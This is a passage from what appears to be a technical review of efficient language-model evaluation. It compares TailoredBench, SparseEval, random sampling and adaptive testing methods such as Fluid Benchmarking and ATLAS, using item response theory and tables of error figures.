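The errors in different models' estimated scores aren't always independent. If the chosen items are harder than average, every model that answers them gets too low a score. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this common shift for random samples and finds that it grows when models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The shift adds to every model's error but has little effect on the ranking, which may help explain why random sampling is closer to TailoredBench on tau than on MAE.

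Ling, Lin and colleagues recommend leaving a comparison unresolved if the tested items can't reliably separate the two models. With 20 to 40 items, many comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard would be left unresolved.

### Larger tests on HellaSwag

TailoredBench's advantage shrinks as every method gets more items. Yuan and colleagues tried larger tests on HellaSwag, where the method had done best:

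| Method | MAE, 50 items | MAE, 150 items | Tau, 50 items | Tau, 150 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| Anchor Points | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.915 | 0.940 |
| gp-IRT | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.869 | 0.936 |
| TailoredBench | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.923 | 0.943 |

With 150 items, gp-IRT has the same MAE as TailoredBench and almost the same tau. Random sampling still has a larger error, but it orders only about four fewer pairs of models correctly per thousand. These 150 items are only 2.5% of the HellaSwag set, so running them still takes little compute. An evaluator who can run that many could give every model the same items and lose very little accuracy.

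### The models and benchmarks in the experiments

Almost all the models in these experiments are open models from 2024 or earlier. Those tested on HellaSwag range from versions of GPT-2 to models with 70 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes ranking easier. Those tested on POPE include a few commercial models, such as GPT-4o. The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2023, and today's leading models get almost everything right on several of them.

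It is hard to predict from these results how TailoredBench would do on models with near-perfect scores. A model that gets 97% on GSM8K fails about 40 of the 1,319 items, so a random sample of 40 items would contain only one or two of those failures. The standard error of that sample's score is 2.7 points, compared with 7.9 for a model at 50%, but rival models may be only a point or less apart. Strong source models would also get most items right, so many columns in the response matrix would be identical and TailoredBench would have little to distinguish one item from another. Weaker source models would give more varied results, but their errors might not resemble the target's.

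The random split between source and target models probably helps TailoredBench too. The model list for GSM8K and Winogrande contains five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B whose names differ only in their training settings. HellaSwag's list has two saved versions of TinyLlama from the same training run. A random split will often put one of these closely related models among the sources and another among the targets. Every method that learns from source models can benefit from this, but TailoredBench specifically looks for the source models closest to each target.

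For a developer comparing versions of one model, this is a realistic test, since results for earlier versions may well be available. It is less informative about a new model from an unfamiliar developer. When Yuan and colleagues removed the Llama models from the sources and used them as targets, TailoredBench's estimates got worse, though they were still better than those from Anchor Points and gp-IRT.

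### Reruns with more and fewer source models

Two later papers compared TailoredBench with their own new methods. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used right-or-wrong results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It set aside 200 models for tuning and testing and used the rest as source models. The paper's method, also called SparseEval, gives every target model the same items. It trains a small neural network to predict the full score from the answers, and repeatedly replaces the least useful items with ones that should correct the network's errors.

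The table below shows their MAE averaged over six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, Winogrande and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions).

| Method | 20 items | 40 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| TailoredBench | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Random items with a trained network | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| SparseEval | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

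These results partly confirm the original ones. With 20 items, TailoredBench had a lower error than both Anchor Points and gp-IRT on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, GSM8K, its error was 5.4 points, the largest of the four named methods. It beat both older methods on only three benchmarks with 40 items and on two with 100 items.

On HellaSwag, where the original advantage was greatest, TailoredBench's MAE with 20 items was 28% lower than the better older method's, compared with 67% lower in the original experiment. Using right-or-wrong results may explain some of the difference, but the source models also changed.

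Random items, with a trained network to turn the answers into an estimate, gave a lower MAE than TailoredBench on four of the six benchmarks with 20 items and on all six with 40. Each method ranked models better on three benchmarks at both sizes. So when there are thousands of source models, learning how to use the answers can matter more for accuracy than choosing the items carefully.

Such a large pool should contain closer matches for each target, so it may seem surprising that TailoredBench didn't gain more from it. One possible reason is that models tie on the probe, since ten right-or-wrong answers can form only 1,024 patterns. Another is the rule for choosing native source models, which keeps roughly the same share of the pool however large it is. In the original GSM8K experiment, which had 150 source and target models in total, the rule kept 40. If Zhang, Guo and colleagues used the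 rule unchanged, a similar share of their pool would be more than a thousand models, many of them not especially close to the target.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used only ten source models. They tested on ARC, GSM8K, two harder text benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro) and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which includes images. As their GSM8K results had suggested, adding items reduced TailoredBench's error only slightly. Its average MAE over the five benchmarks was 8.2 points with 10 items, 7.6 with 20 and 7.2 with 50. Over the same item counts, random sampling's error fell from 10.9 points to 7.7 and then 4.7, and gp-IRT's fell from 8.7 to 6.2 and then 3.9.

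The rankings showed the same pattern. With 10 items, TailoredBench's average Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.69, slightly above random sampling's 0.67. With 50 items, it was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for random sampling. The two papers share authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain these results.

The G-set usually has 10 items, so if the researchers kept that size, every target in the 10-item test answered the same items, and only the grouping and the estimate differed between targets. TailoredBench had a slightly lower MAE in this test than random sampling, Anchor Points and gp-IRT, the three other methods in the main comparison. Its advantage disappeared once it began to choose additional items for each target. With so few source models, this is weak evidence about tailoring in general, but it suggests that the tailored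 estimate can be useful even without tailored items.

In both reruns, TailoredBench's error largely levelled off as the test grew. On GSM8K in the SparseEval paper, it was 4.2 points with both 40 and 100 items. Error from random variation in the choice of items should shrink as more items are tested, so a constant error suggests that the predictions for untested items are biased. Even with 100 items tested, those predictions make up 92% of the GSM8K score.

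### Other evidence about the rival methods

Researchers who rerun a rival's method may not get its best results. SparseEval was far ahead of its rivals in one paper but far behind random sampling when Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested it. Across 44 text benchmarks, with tests covering from 2% to 50% of the items, its average MAE was 11.9 points, compared with 3.5 for random sampling and 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks, the parent method of gp-IRT. SparseEval may have had too little training data, since its paper notes that training needs enough source models to work well.

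Ling, Zhong and colleagues also improved on random sampling with little extra computation. Their method, BestRand, draws many random sets of items and runs a few models on a larger pool that contains them all. It keeps the set on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. Every target model then answers that set. The average MAE on the text benchmarks fell to 2.9 points, and very bad samples became less common. TailoredBench wasn't part of their main comparison, so it's unclear whether it has an advantage over BestRand.

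Anchor Points and gp-IRT can also do better than they did in the TailoredBench experiments. Bowyer and colleagues kept the items each method chose but replaced its formula for the full score with a regression, fitted to the source models' answers on those items and their full scores. This generally reduced the errors, except when there were very few source models. They didn't rerun TailoredBench, but an evaluator could try the same change there, because the source models have already answered every item that might appear in a target's N-set.

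## How computerised adaptive testing picks questions one at a time

In computerised adaptive testing (CAT), a computer chooses the next item after each answer, based on the properties of the items and how able the test taker seems so far. TailoredBench adapts the test to a model only once, after the ten probe items.

Examiners adapted tests by hand long before they had computers, as in Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test for children. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) illustrates the method with 210 items, ten at each of 21 levels of difficulty. The examiner starts near the child's expected level, moves down until the child gets all ten items at a level right, and then moves up until the child gets all ten wrong. The child in the example answers 60 items, and the examiner skips 50 easier ones and 100 harder ones.

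By the 1960s psychologists called this tailored testing. In *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, Lord (1968) compared simple rules for choosing each item based on earlier answers and for scoring the result. Computers made the method practical from the early 1970s. According to the publisher Guilford Press's biography *David J. Weiss*, Weiss's research at the University of Minnesota was the basis for an adaptive version of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, the US military's entrance test. The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, also adapts after every item.

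### Ability, difficulty and the chance of a right answer

CAT needs a formula that connects a test taker's ability to their chance of getting a particular item right. Item response theory (IRT) supplies several. The two-parameter logistic model is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here P is the chance of a right answer and θ (theta) is the test taker's ability. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which that chance is 50%. Its discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. If *a* is 1.5, a test taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 82% chance, and a test taker one unit below has an 18% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two test takers much less well.

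Ability is usually measured in standard deviations, based on the group whose answers were used to build the scale. An ability of 1.6 therefore means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). For a language model, the group is the set of source models.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing level, *c*, which is the chance that even a very weak test taker gets the item right:

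P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

For a multiple-choice item with four options, *c* might be about 0.25. At θ = *b*, the chance of a right answer is then 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

The name "guessing level" can mislead. Zhuang and colleagues estimated a value of 0.63 for a GSM8K item that asks how many thorns are on three rose bushes with 25 roses each and eight thorns per rose. The item offers no answer choices, so a model is unlikely to get 600 by blind guessing. More plausibly, even the weakest models in the data could often multiply three numbers.

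The evaluator estimates *a*, *b* and perhaps *c* for every item from the response matrix before testing any target model. This is item calibration.

Both formulas assume local independence, which means that among test takers of the same ability, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. The computer can then multiply the probabilities of the individual answers to find how likely a whole series of answers is at each ability. The assumption fails when, for example, five questions depend on the same reading passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, and the computer would count one mistake as five pieces of evidence. The ability estimate would then look more certain than it is.

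### How informative an item is

Fisher information measures how much an item's answer should sharpen the ability estimate at a given ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

This is highest when P is 0.5, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the test taker's ability. If a right answer is almost certain, getting one adds little. Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up, and it determines the standard error of the ability estimate:

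standard error = 1 / √(total information)

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5. An item matched to the test taker's ability provides information of 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. On an item two units too easy, the chance of a right answer is 95%, and the information is 0.10. An item two units too hard provides the same information. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1 / 0.3², or 11.1, which takes about 20 matched items or about 110 items that are two units too easy or too hard.

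Discrimination matters too, because the formula squares it. With *a* = 0.75 instead of 1.5, the test would need about 79 matched items.

The three-parameter model has a longer formula:

information = *a*² × ((1 − P) / P) × ((P − *c*) / (1 − *c*))²

With a guessing level of 0.25, the matched item's information falls from 0.56 to 0.34, because some right answers are lucky guesses. The test would need about 33 such items instead of 20. The best item's difficulty is now below the test taker's ability, by about 0.2 units here. Zhuang and colleagues introduce the three-parameter model in their main text but then give the shorter information formula, which is correct only when *c* is zero and would give 0.53 instead of 0.34 for this item. Evaluators should use the general formula in their appendix, which works for both models, when items have a guessing level.

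A fixed test can't match every test taker's ability. Weiss simulated one with 50 highly discriminating items, all of medium difficulty. The standard error was about 0.12 for test takers of average ability but more than 0.50 for those 1.8 units above average, and scores at that higher level were half a unit too high on average. A 50-item adaptive test had almost no bias at any of the five ability levels in the simulation.

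### The loop, on an invented model

The computer runs the test as a loop:

1. It starts with an initial ability estimate, often the average of the calibration group.
2. It calculates the information of every unused item at the current estimate and gives the test taker the item with the most.
3. It scores the answer.
4. It recalculates the ability estimate and its standard error from all the answers so far.
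5. It stops if the test has met the stopping rule, and otherwise returns to step 2.

In an invented example, the computer tests a target model, M, using a pool of 610 items, ten at each difficulty level from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1. Every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a guessing parameter of 0. The computer starts with a bell curve of possible abilities, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the curve's height at each ability by the likelihood of all the answers so far, and the ability with the highest result becomes its estimate for M.

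| Item | Difficulty | M's answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.52 |

The computer picks each new item so that its difficulty equals the latest estimate of M's ability, which makes M's estimated chance of answering correctly about 50% each time. The first answer moves the estimate by 0.5 and the fifth by 0.2, because each new answer is combined with more earlier ones. After about 14 more well-matched items, the standard error would fall to 0.3.

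M got three of the five items right, but that 60% is not an estimate of its accuracy. A much stronger model would also get about half its items right, because the computer would give it harder ones. In a real test record that Weiss presents, the test taker got 15 of the last 28 items right.

To estimate M's score on the whole benchmark, the evaluator averages M's chance of success over all 610 items, assuming an ability of 0.6. This average is also about 60%, because the pool is centred on zero. With 19 items, the adaptive test would have a standard error of 0.3 units of ability, which in this pool is about 5 points of accuracy. The plain average of 19 random items would have a standard error of about 11 points. Scoring those same random items with the IRT model would reduce the error to about 7 points. So most of the improvement in this example comes from taking the items' difficulties into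 account when scoring, and a smaller part from choosing the items adaptively. Real items won't fit the model as perfectly as these do.

### Starting and stopping

The starting point usually matters little. The computer can use earlier information about the test taker, give everyone the same first item, or choose the first item at random from a limited range. Weiss shows a test in which the second, third and fourth items were among the hardest in the pool. The ability estimate was 2.66 after the fourth item and had fallen to 0.55 by item 25.

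Without the bell curve in the example, the most likely ability after a single right answer would be infinite, and it would stay infinite until the test taker got something wrong. Many adaptive tests use the bell curve only until they have at least one right and one wrong answer. An evaluator may need to keep it for a very strong language model, which could get every item right.

A stopping rule based on the standard error gives every test taker roughly equal precision, though the number of items varies. In one of Weiss's records, a standard-error limit of 0.25 would have ended the test after nine items with an ability estimate of −0.25, compared with −0.21 after 30 items. Another test taker reached the maximum length of 40 items with a standard error of 0.22, still above the 0.20 target.

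If the purpose is to decide whether someone is above or below a cutoff, the test can stop with a larger standard error. The test with the three very hard items ended after 25 items with a standard error of 0.43, because the estimate plus one standard error was below the cutoff of 1.0. The nursing exam has a stricter rule. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, it normally stops once there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. If a candidate is too close to the standard to reach that certainty, the exam continues to its maximum length and the final ability estimate decides the result. A third rule covers candidates who run out of time.

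An evaluator could use a cutoff in the same way to check whether a new model is better than an existing one. The closer the two models are in ability, the more items the test would need.

### Exposure control and content balancing

A computer that always picks the most informative item will use some items constantly and others hardly ever. If every test starts from the same ability estimate, everyone gets the same first item, and test takers of similar ability get many of the same later items. They can then tell others what those items are.

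This happened to the computerised Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools used for admissions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), 20 employees of a test-preparation firm memorised much of the test in a few weeks. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the exam, temporarily suspended the computerised version. Viadero (1998) puts the number of test takers at 22 and reports that the company, Kaplan, later paid ETS $150,000 to settle a lawsuit and agreed not to do it again. CBS News reported that ETS returned to the paper version in four countries in 2002, after answers appeared online and scores there rose.

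Exposure control limits how often any one item appears. A simple method is to choose at random from the five or ten most informative items instead of always taking the best. In the invented pool this would add almost no length to the test, because there are ten equally good items at every level. In a real pool the alternatives are usually less informative, so the test needs more items to reach the same precision.

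Content balancing gives each topic a set share of the test. Weiss's example is a school mathematics test with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These topics may differ in difficulty, so a computer that selects items only by information could give one child mostly addition and another mostly division.

The same problem could arise with MMLU's 57 subjects. If the most discriminating items were concentrated in a few subjects, the ability estimate would mainly reflect those subjects. A 30-item test can't include every subject, but the evaluator could combine them into a few broad groups and fix each group's share of the test. Weiss also describes lists of "enemy" items, which shouldn't appear in the same test because one gives a clue to another or is almost identical to it. Such lists help preserve local independence and would be useful for any benchmark with many near-duplicates.

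### Multistage tests and TailoredBench

A multistage test adapts between blocks of items instead of after every item. Hendrickson (2007), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Multistage Testing*, describes it as a compromise between a fixed test and one that adapts item by item. The digital SAT, a US college admissions test, has two stages in each section. Students answer 27 reading and writing questions, and their results determine which 27 they get next (College Board, 2024). The mathematics section has two blocks of 22. According to ETS, the GRE now works similarly. The multistage format lets students go back and change answers within a block.

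In *A Theoretical Study of Two-Stage Testing* (1969), Lord calculated how well nearly 200 two-stage designs would measure ability. In each design, the score on a first "routing" test decided which of several second tests the test taker got. When guessing was impossible, the best 60-item designs did about as well as a good item-by-item procedure across most of the useful range of ability. They needed a pool of slightly more than 200 items, compared with perhaps 600 for the item-by-item test. But when test takers could guess 20% of the answers correctly, no two-stage design did as well as the item-by-item procedure.

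Lord found that a routing test that was too short sent people to the wrong second test, while one that was too long left too few items for the second test. Seven items seemed to work better than three or eleven when there were up to four second tests. The G-set in TailoredBench involves the same trade-off, although Yuan and colleagues found that its size had little effect on average.

TailoredBench has the layout of a two-stage test, with the G-set as the routing test. It most resembles "on-the-fly" assembly, in which the computer builds each new block of questions for the individual test taker. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Research on Multistage Testing*, trace this variant to work published in 2015. On-the-fly assembly matches the next block to the updated ability estimate, whereas TailoredBench builds it from the results of source models with similar errors.

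If two target models got the same number of G-set items right, a routing rule based on that number would send both to the same second block. TailoredBench could choose different items for them if they got different G-set items right.

| | TailoredBench | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Accuracy on the full benchmark, or average probability of the correct option | Ability, which the evaluator can convert to expected accuracy |
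| What it needs for each item | Every source model's result | Estimated difficulty, discrimination and sometimes guessing level |
| What guides selection | The errors of similar source models | Fisher information at the current ability estimate |
| Rounds of selection for a target | One, after the probe | One after each answer |
| Standard error for each target | Not part of the estimate | Recalculated after each answer |
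| When the test ends | At a preset number of items | At a preset precision, a clear decision or a maximum length |

TailoredBench is harder to use for decisions about a single model because Yuan and colleagues' formula gives an estimated score without a standard error. Every target model gets the same number of items, however unusual its answers are. An evaluator could treat some of the source models as targets and compare their estimated scores with their known scores. That would show the typical error, but not which new models have unusually bad estimates.

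CAT's standard error is specific to each test taker, but it is correct only if the IRT model is correct. It doesn't account for errors in the estimated difficulties, or for an AI model being strong in some subjects and weak in others. Comparing estimates with known scores measures the error from all of these problems, so it would be sensible to do the same check for CAT, after converting each ability estimate to accuracy, instead of relying on the standard error alone.

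### The case for testing AI this way

Zhuang and colleagues argue that evaluators should move from fixed benchmarks to adaptive tests. They say adaptive tests are less expensive, since a model that keeps failing hard items doesn't need to try even harder ones. They also say that plain accuracy treats all items as equally valuable, although some are too easy to guess and others contain errors. An ability estimate accounts for the items' properties and comes with a measure of uncertainty. It can also put results from different benchmarks on one scale if those benchmarks share some items or test takers.

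Zhuang and colleagues think computerised adaptive testing (CAT) can work for AI because most language models have similar architectures, learn to predict the next piece of text, and may train on overlapping data. Item properties estimated from earlier models should therefore apply to new ones. CAT and fixed subsets both depend on much the same assumption, so both carry the risk that a new model will be different. Zhuang and colleagues accept that it is not yet clear whether methods from human testing fully apply to AI.

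Their experiments only partly support the argument. In a simulation based on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the adaptive test used at most a fifth as many items as random sampling to reach the same precision. But they generated each simulated model's answers from an ability they had assigned it, so the simulation can't show how well the method works when answers don't fit an ability scale.

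They also tested CAT on the real answers of 20 language models on MATH. CAT agreed better with the full ranking than random items did, but it took about 60% of the items to reach its highest agreement, a far smaller saving than the simulation suggests. For random items, IRT scores also gave better rankings than plain accuracy, which is consistent with the invented example. Two later adaptive tests for language models, Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS, provide more direct evidence.

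Item calibration can also help evaluators find faulty items. Zhuang and colleagues cite an item from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, with a strongly negative discrimination, meaning that better models were less likely to get it right. The item asks why demand for rentals decreased, and the answer marked correct is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. Evaluators can search for items with negative discrimination and check them by hand.

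Not every faulty item stands out like this. In one of the hardest GSM8K items that Zhuang and colleagues present, a man runs a 900-watt air conditioner for eight hours a day, and the task is to work out how much energy he will save in 30 days if he runs it for five fewer hours a day. The saving is 0.9 × 5 × 30, or 135 kilowatt-hours, but the answer key gives 81, which is the energy he would still use. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the item's high difficulty, 5.0, to the number of steps. A simpler explanation is that correct answers are marked wrong. The item's estimated discrimination is 1.01, almost the same as the easy rose-bush item's, so a search for negative values would miss it.

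Items with wrong answer keys could do more harm in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. A random sample includes them only as often as they occur in the benchmark. CAT selects items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, and for a very strong model, many of the remaining items that appear hard may have wrong answer keys. An evaluator should check the hardest items before using them to compare leading models.

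### How AI models differ from human test takers

A short test helps human test-takers as well as the examiner, because people get tired and their concentration and mood can affect their answers. A language model doesn't tire, so for AI the main benefit of a shorter test is lower cost. The order of the items also doesn't matter if the evaluator gives each one in a separate session.

People also remember what they have seen, so an examiner can't ask the same question ten times and treat the results as separate attempts. Starting a new session removes a language model's memory of its earlier answers, but its answers can still vary. Zhuang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same question in five sessions and got four different answers, only one of them correct. Repeating an item gives a better estimate of the model's chance of getting that item right, but ten attempts at one item provide less information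 about the model's ability than ten different items would. Treating the repeated attempts as locally independent would greatly overstate the precision of the ability estimate.

Some models can be set to give the same answer every time. With that setting, the 50% chance in the IRT formula describes how often models of that ability get the item right, not how one model's answers vary between runs. Repeating the item would add no information, but another item of the same difficulty would.

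Test security is a different problem for AI because a model can learn benchmark items from its training data, and a single developer could use leaked items to train many later models. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether item calibration can detect such leaks by revealing answers or hints for half the items from three benchmarks in the models' prompts. The estimated guessing levels were significantly higher for those items. Widespread leaks can therefore be detectable in the response matrix, but a leak that affects only one new target model would not change guessing levels estimated from earlier models. To detect that leak, the evaluator would have to check the target's own answers for patterns such as success on very hard items combined with failure on easy ones.

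Zhuang and colleagues also say that adaptive testing prevents further contamination because each model answers only some of the items. This is true of the items a model never receives, but the GRE case shows how quickly a group of test takers can collect the items that an adaptive test uses most. A developer who tests many versions of a model could do the same by saving the prompts. Exposure control would therefore be worthwhile for a private benchmark, but it offers little protection for a public one, since anyone can already download every item.

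The most useful difference between testing people and testing language models may be that a model can take the whole benchmark after the adaptive test. Evaluators can run a few target models on every item and measure how far the adaptive estimates were from the models' scores on the full benchmark. Few people could answer thousands of questions under constant conditions, so examiners have to judge a short test largely by statistical theory and by comparison with other tests.

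## What adaptive tests of language models have found

During training, developers save and test versions of a model called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may do little better than guess, and a late one may get most items right, so a small set of items that suits one can be nearly useless for the other. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem by selecting items one at a time.

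Fluid Benchmarking runs the CAT loop with the two-parameter model and a fixed number of items. The researchers calibrated the items on 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each of six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. The models in those runs had 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters, and none was closely related to the 102 calibration models.

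Hofmann and colleagues first tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks, but it hid a decline in the truthfulness of one model, Amber. As Amber trained, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its ability on the shared scale rose because the scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

The TailoredBench experiments measured how close each estimate came to the model's score on the full benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues used three other measures:

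- **Rank distance.** They ranked a model by its short test on one benchmark and by its accuracy on a second benchmark of similar skills, and counted the places between the two ranks. They paired ARC with MMLU, and HellaSwag with Winogrande. A small distance suggests that the short test measures something broader than success on its own items.
- **Total variation.** They added up every rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints and divided the sum by the overall change from first to last. A steady climb gives a value of about 1, and a jagged curve gives a higher one.
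- **Rank correlation.** This is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with plain accuracy on random items, and with IRT scoring of random items.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, IRT scoring | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
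| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Total variation | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, IRT scoring | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation | Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| | Random items, IRT scoring | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

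With ten items, Fluid Benchmarking cut the rank distance from 20.0 places to 10.1, but with 500 items it cut the distance only from 9.1 to 8.3. Its advantage in producing smoother training curves persisted better in larger tests. Ten adaptive items gave about as smooth a curve as 500 random ones, and 500 adaptive items halved the remaining variation.

A smoother curve can show progress that is not visible in accuracy. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptive items kept rising.

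The number of items needed also changed during training. In a separate trial, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. One model needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a rank distance of 9.1, slightly worse than the 8.8 that Fluid Benchmarking achieved with 50 items. Its total variation was 23.8, compared with only 10.2 for 500 random items, which is odd because more items should mean less noise. The cause may be the measure, which divides by the change from first checkpoint to last and so gives a very large value to a model that ends close to where it started. MMLU seems to produce several of these values. With 100 random items, its total variation was 49.7, compared with 3.8 for HellaSwag. The averages in the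 table therefore depend heavily on MMLU.

### How much comes from scoring and how much from selection

Fluid Benchmarking replaces accuracy with an IRT ability estimate and chooses the items adaptively. The middle row for each measure uses IRT scoring with random items, which separates the effects of the two changes.

Most of the improvement in rank distance came from IRT scoring. With 100 items, scoring alone reduced the distance by 6.3 places, and adaptive selection reduced it by a further 1.9. With ten items, the two reductions were closer, at 5.9 and 4.0 places.

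The pattern reverses for total variation, a measure of noise, on tests of 50 or more items, where adaptive selection helped more than IRT scoring. With 100 items, selection reduced total variation by 11.7 and scoring reduced it by 2.0. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that scoring improves validity, meaning how well a test predicts results beyond its own items, and that selection reduces noise. With only ten items, though, scoring accounted for more than half of the noise reduction.

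The results for individual benchmarks support item selection more strongly than the averages do. With 100 random items, IRT scoring made the curves more jagged than accuracy did on GSM8K, HellaSwag and Winogrande, but a large improvement on MMLU hides this in the average. Without MMLU, the average total variation is 13.8 for accuracy, 17.2 for IRT scoring of random items and 6.0 for Fluid Benchmarking.

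These figures bear on an earlier dispute. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried tinyBenchmarks on their own models and wrote of "the false promise of item response theory for LLMs". It estimated a single model's score fairly accurately. But its estimates varied much more than full-benchmark scores between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The estimates also oscillated more during training. Madaan and colleagues therefore warned against using such methods to compare models, since a developer could mistake a difference caused by the seed for the effect of a change in training.

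Hofmann and colleagues replied under the heading "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They confirmed part of the criticism. With 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had a total variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for random sampling. But Fluid Benchmarking had 6.1, so they blamed the fixed selection of items rather than IRT. Their results answer the complaint about oscillation during training but only partly answer the one about seeds, because the experiments measured changes between checkpoints of the same run, not differences between runs.

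Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), who introduced ATLAS in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, also found that IRT scoring can make rankings more consistent. They split each of five benchmarks into random halves and ranked models on each half, once by accuracy and once by IRT ability estimates. On Winogrande, the Spearman correlation between the two halves' rankings was 0.94 with accuracy and 0.98 with ability. On HellaSwag, it was above 0.99 with either. The gain was larger between related tests. For GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the correlation between rankings was 0.50 with accuracy and 0.74 with ability. These gains did not require adaptive selection, so an evaluator with calibrated items could get them from a fixed test.

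Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty items. Hofmann and colleagues counted the known labelling errors in 100-item MMLU tests and found an average of 0.75 in randomly selected tests, compared with 0.01 in adaptive ones. Better models are often no more likely than weaker ones to match a wrong answer key, so such items tend to have low discrimination and are rarely selected.

This evidence is reassuring about wrong answer keys in adaptive tests, but it comes from checkpoints of mostly 7-billion-parameter models. It doesn't cover very strong models, where the risk is greatest.

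### ATLAS and the choice of units

ATLAS is meant for finished models, and its calibration data are far larger. Li and colleagues calibrated each benchmark on 3,467 to 4,680 leaderboard models and tested the method on another 386 to 521. They used the three-parameter model.

Before calibration, the researchers removed items that more than 95% of models got right, items with almost no variation in results, and items on which success correlated only weakly with the total score. This left an item bank of 1,306 of GSM8K's 1,319 items but only 839 of ARC's 1,172, so the ARC item bank differs noticeably from the original benchmark.

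ATLAS starts every model at an ability of zero. For each item after the first, it picks at random from the five most informative unused items to control item exposure. It stops once the standard error falls to a chosen threshold, but never before 30 items or after 500. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

The researchers compared ATLAS with 100 random items, tinyBenchmarks and two versions of metabench, another set of fixed subsets built with IRT. The table gives the results for the strictest threshold. "Best fixed" is whichever of the three fixed subsets had the lowest error on that benchmark and measure, and it contains between 97 and 249 items.

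| Benchmark | Average items, ATLAS | Ability MAE: ATLAS | 100 random | Best fixed | Accuracy MAE (points): ATLAS | 100 random | Best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.072 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.198 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.096 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
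| ARC Challenge | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

ATLAS had the lowest error in ability units on three benchmarks and came close to the lowest on Winogrande, with far fewer items than the best fixed subset. Most of that advantage disappears when error is measured in accuracy units. Its average error over the five benchmarks was then 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 for 100 random items, and it was clearly worse on GSM8K.

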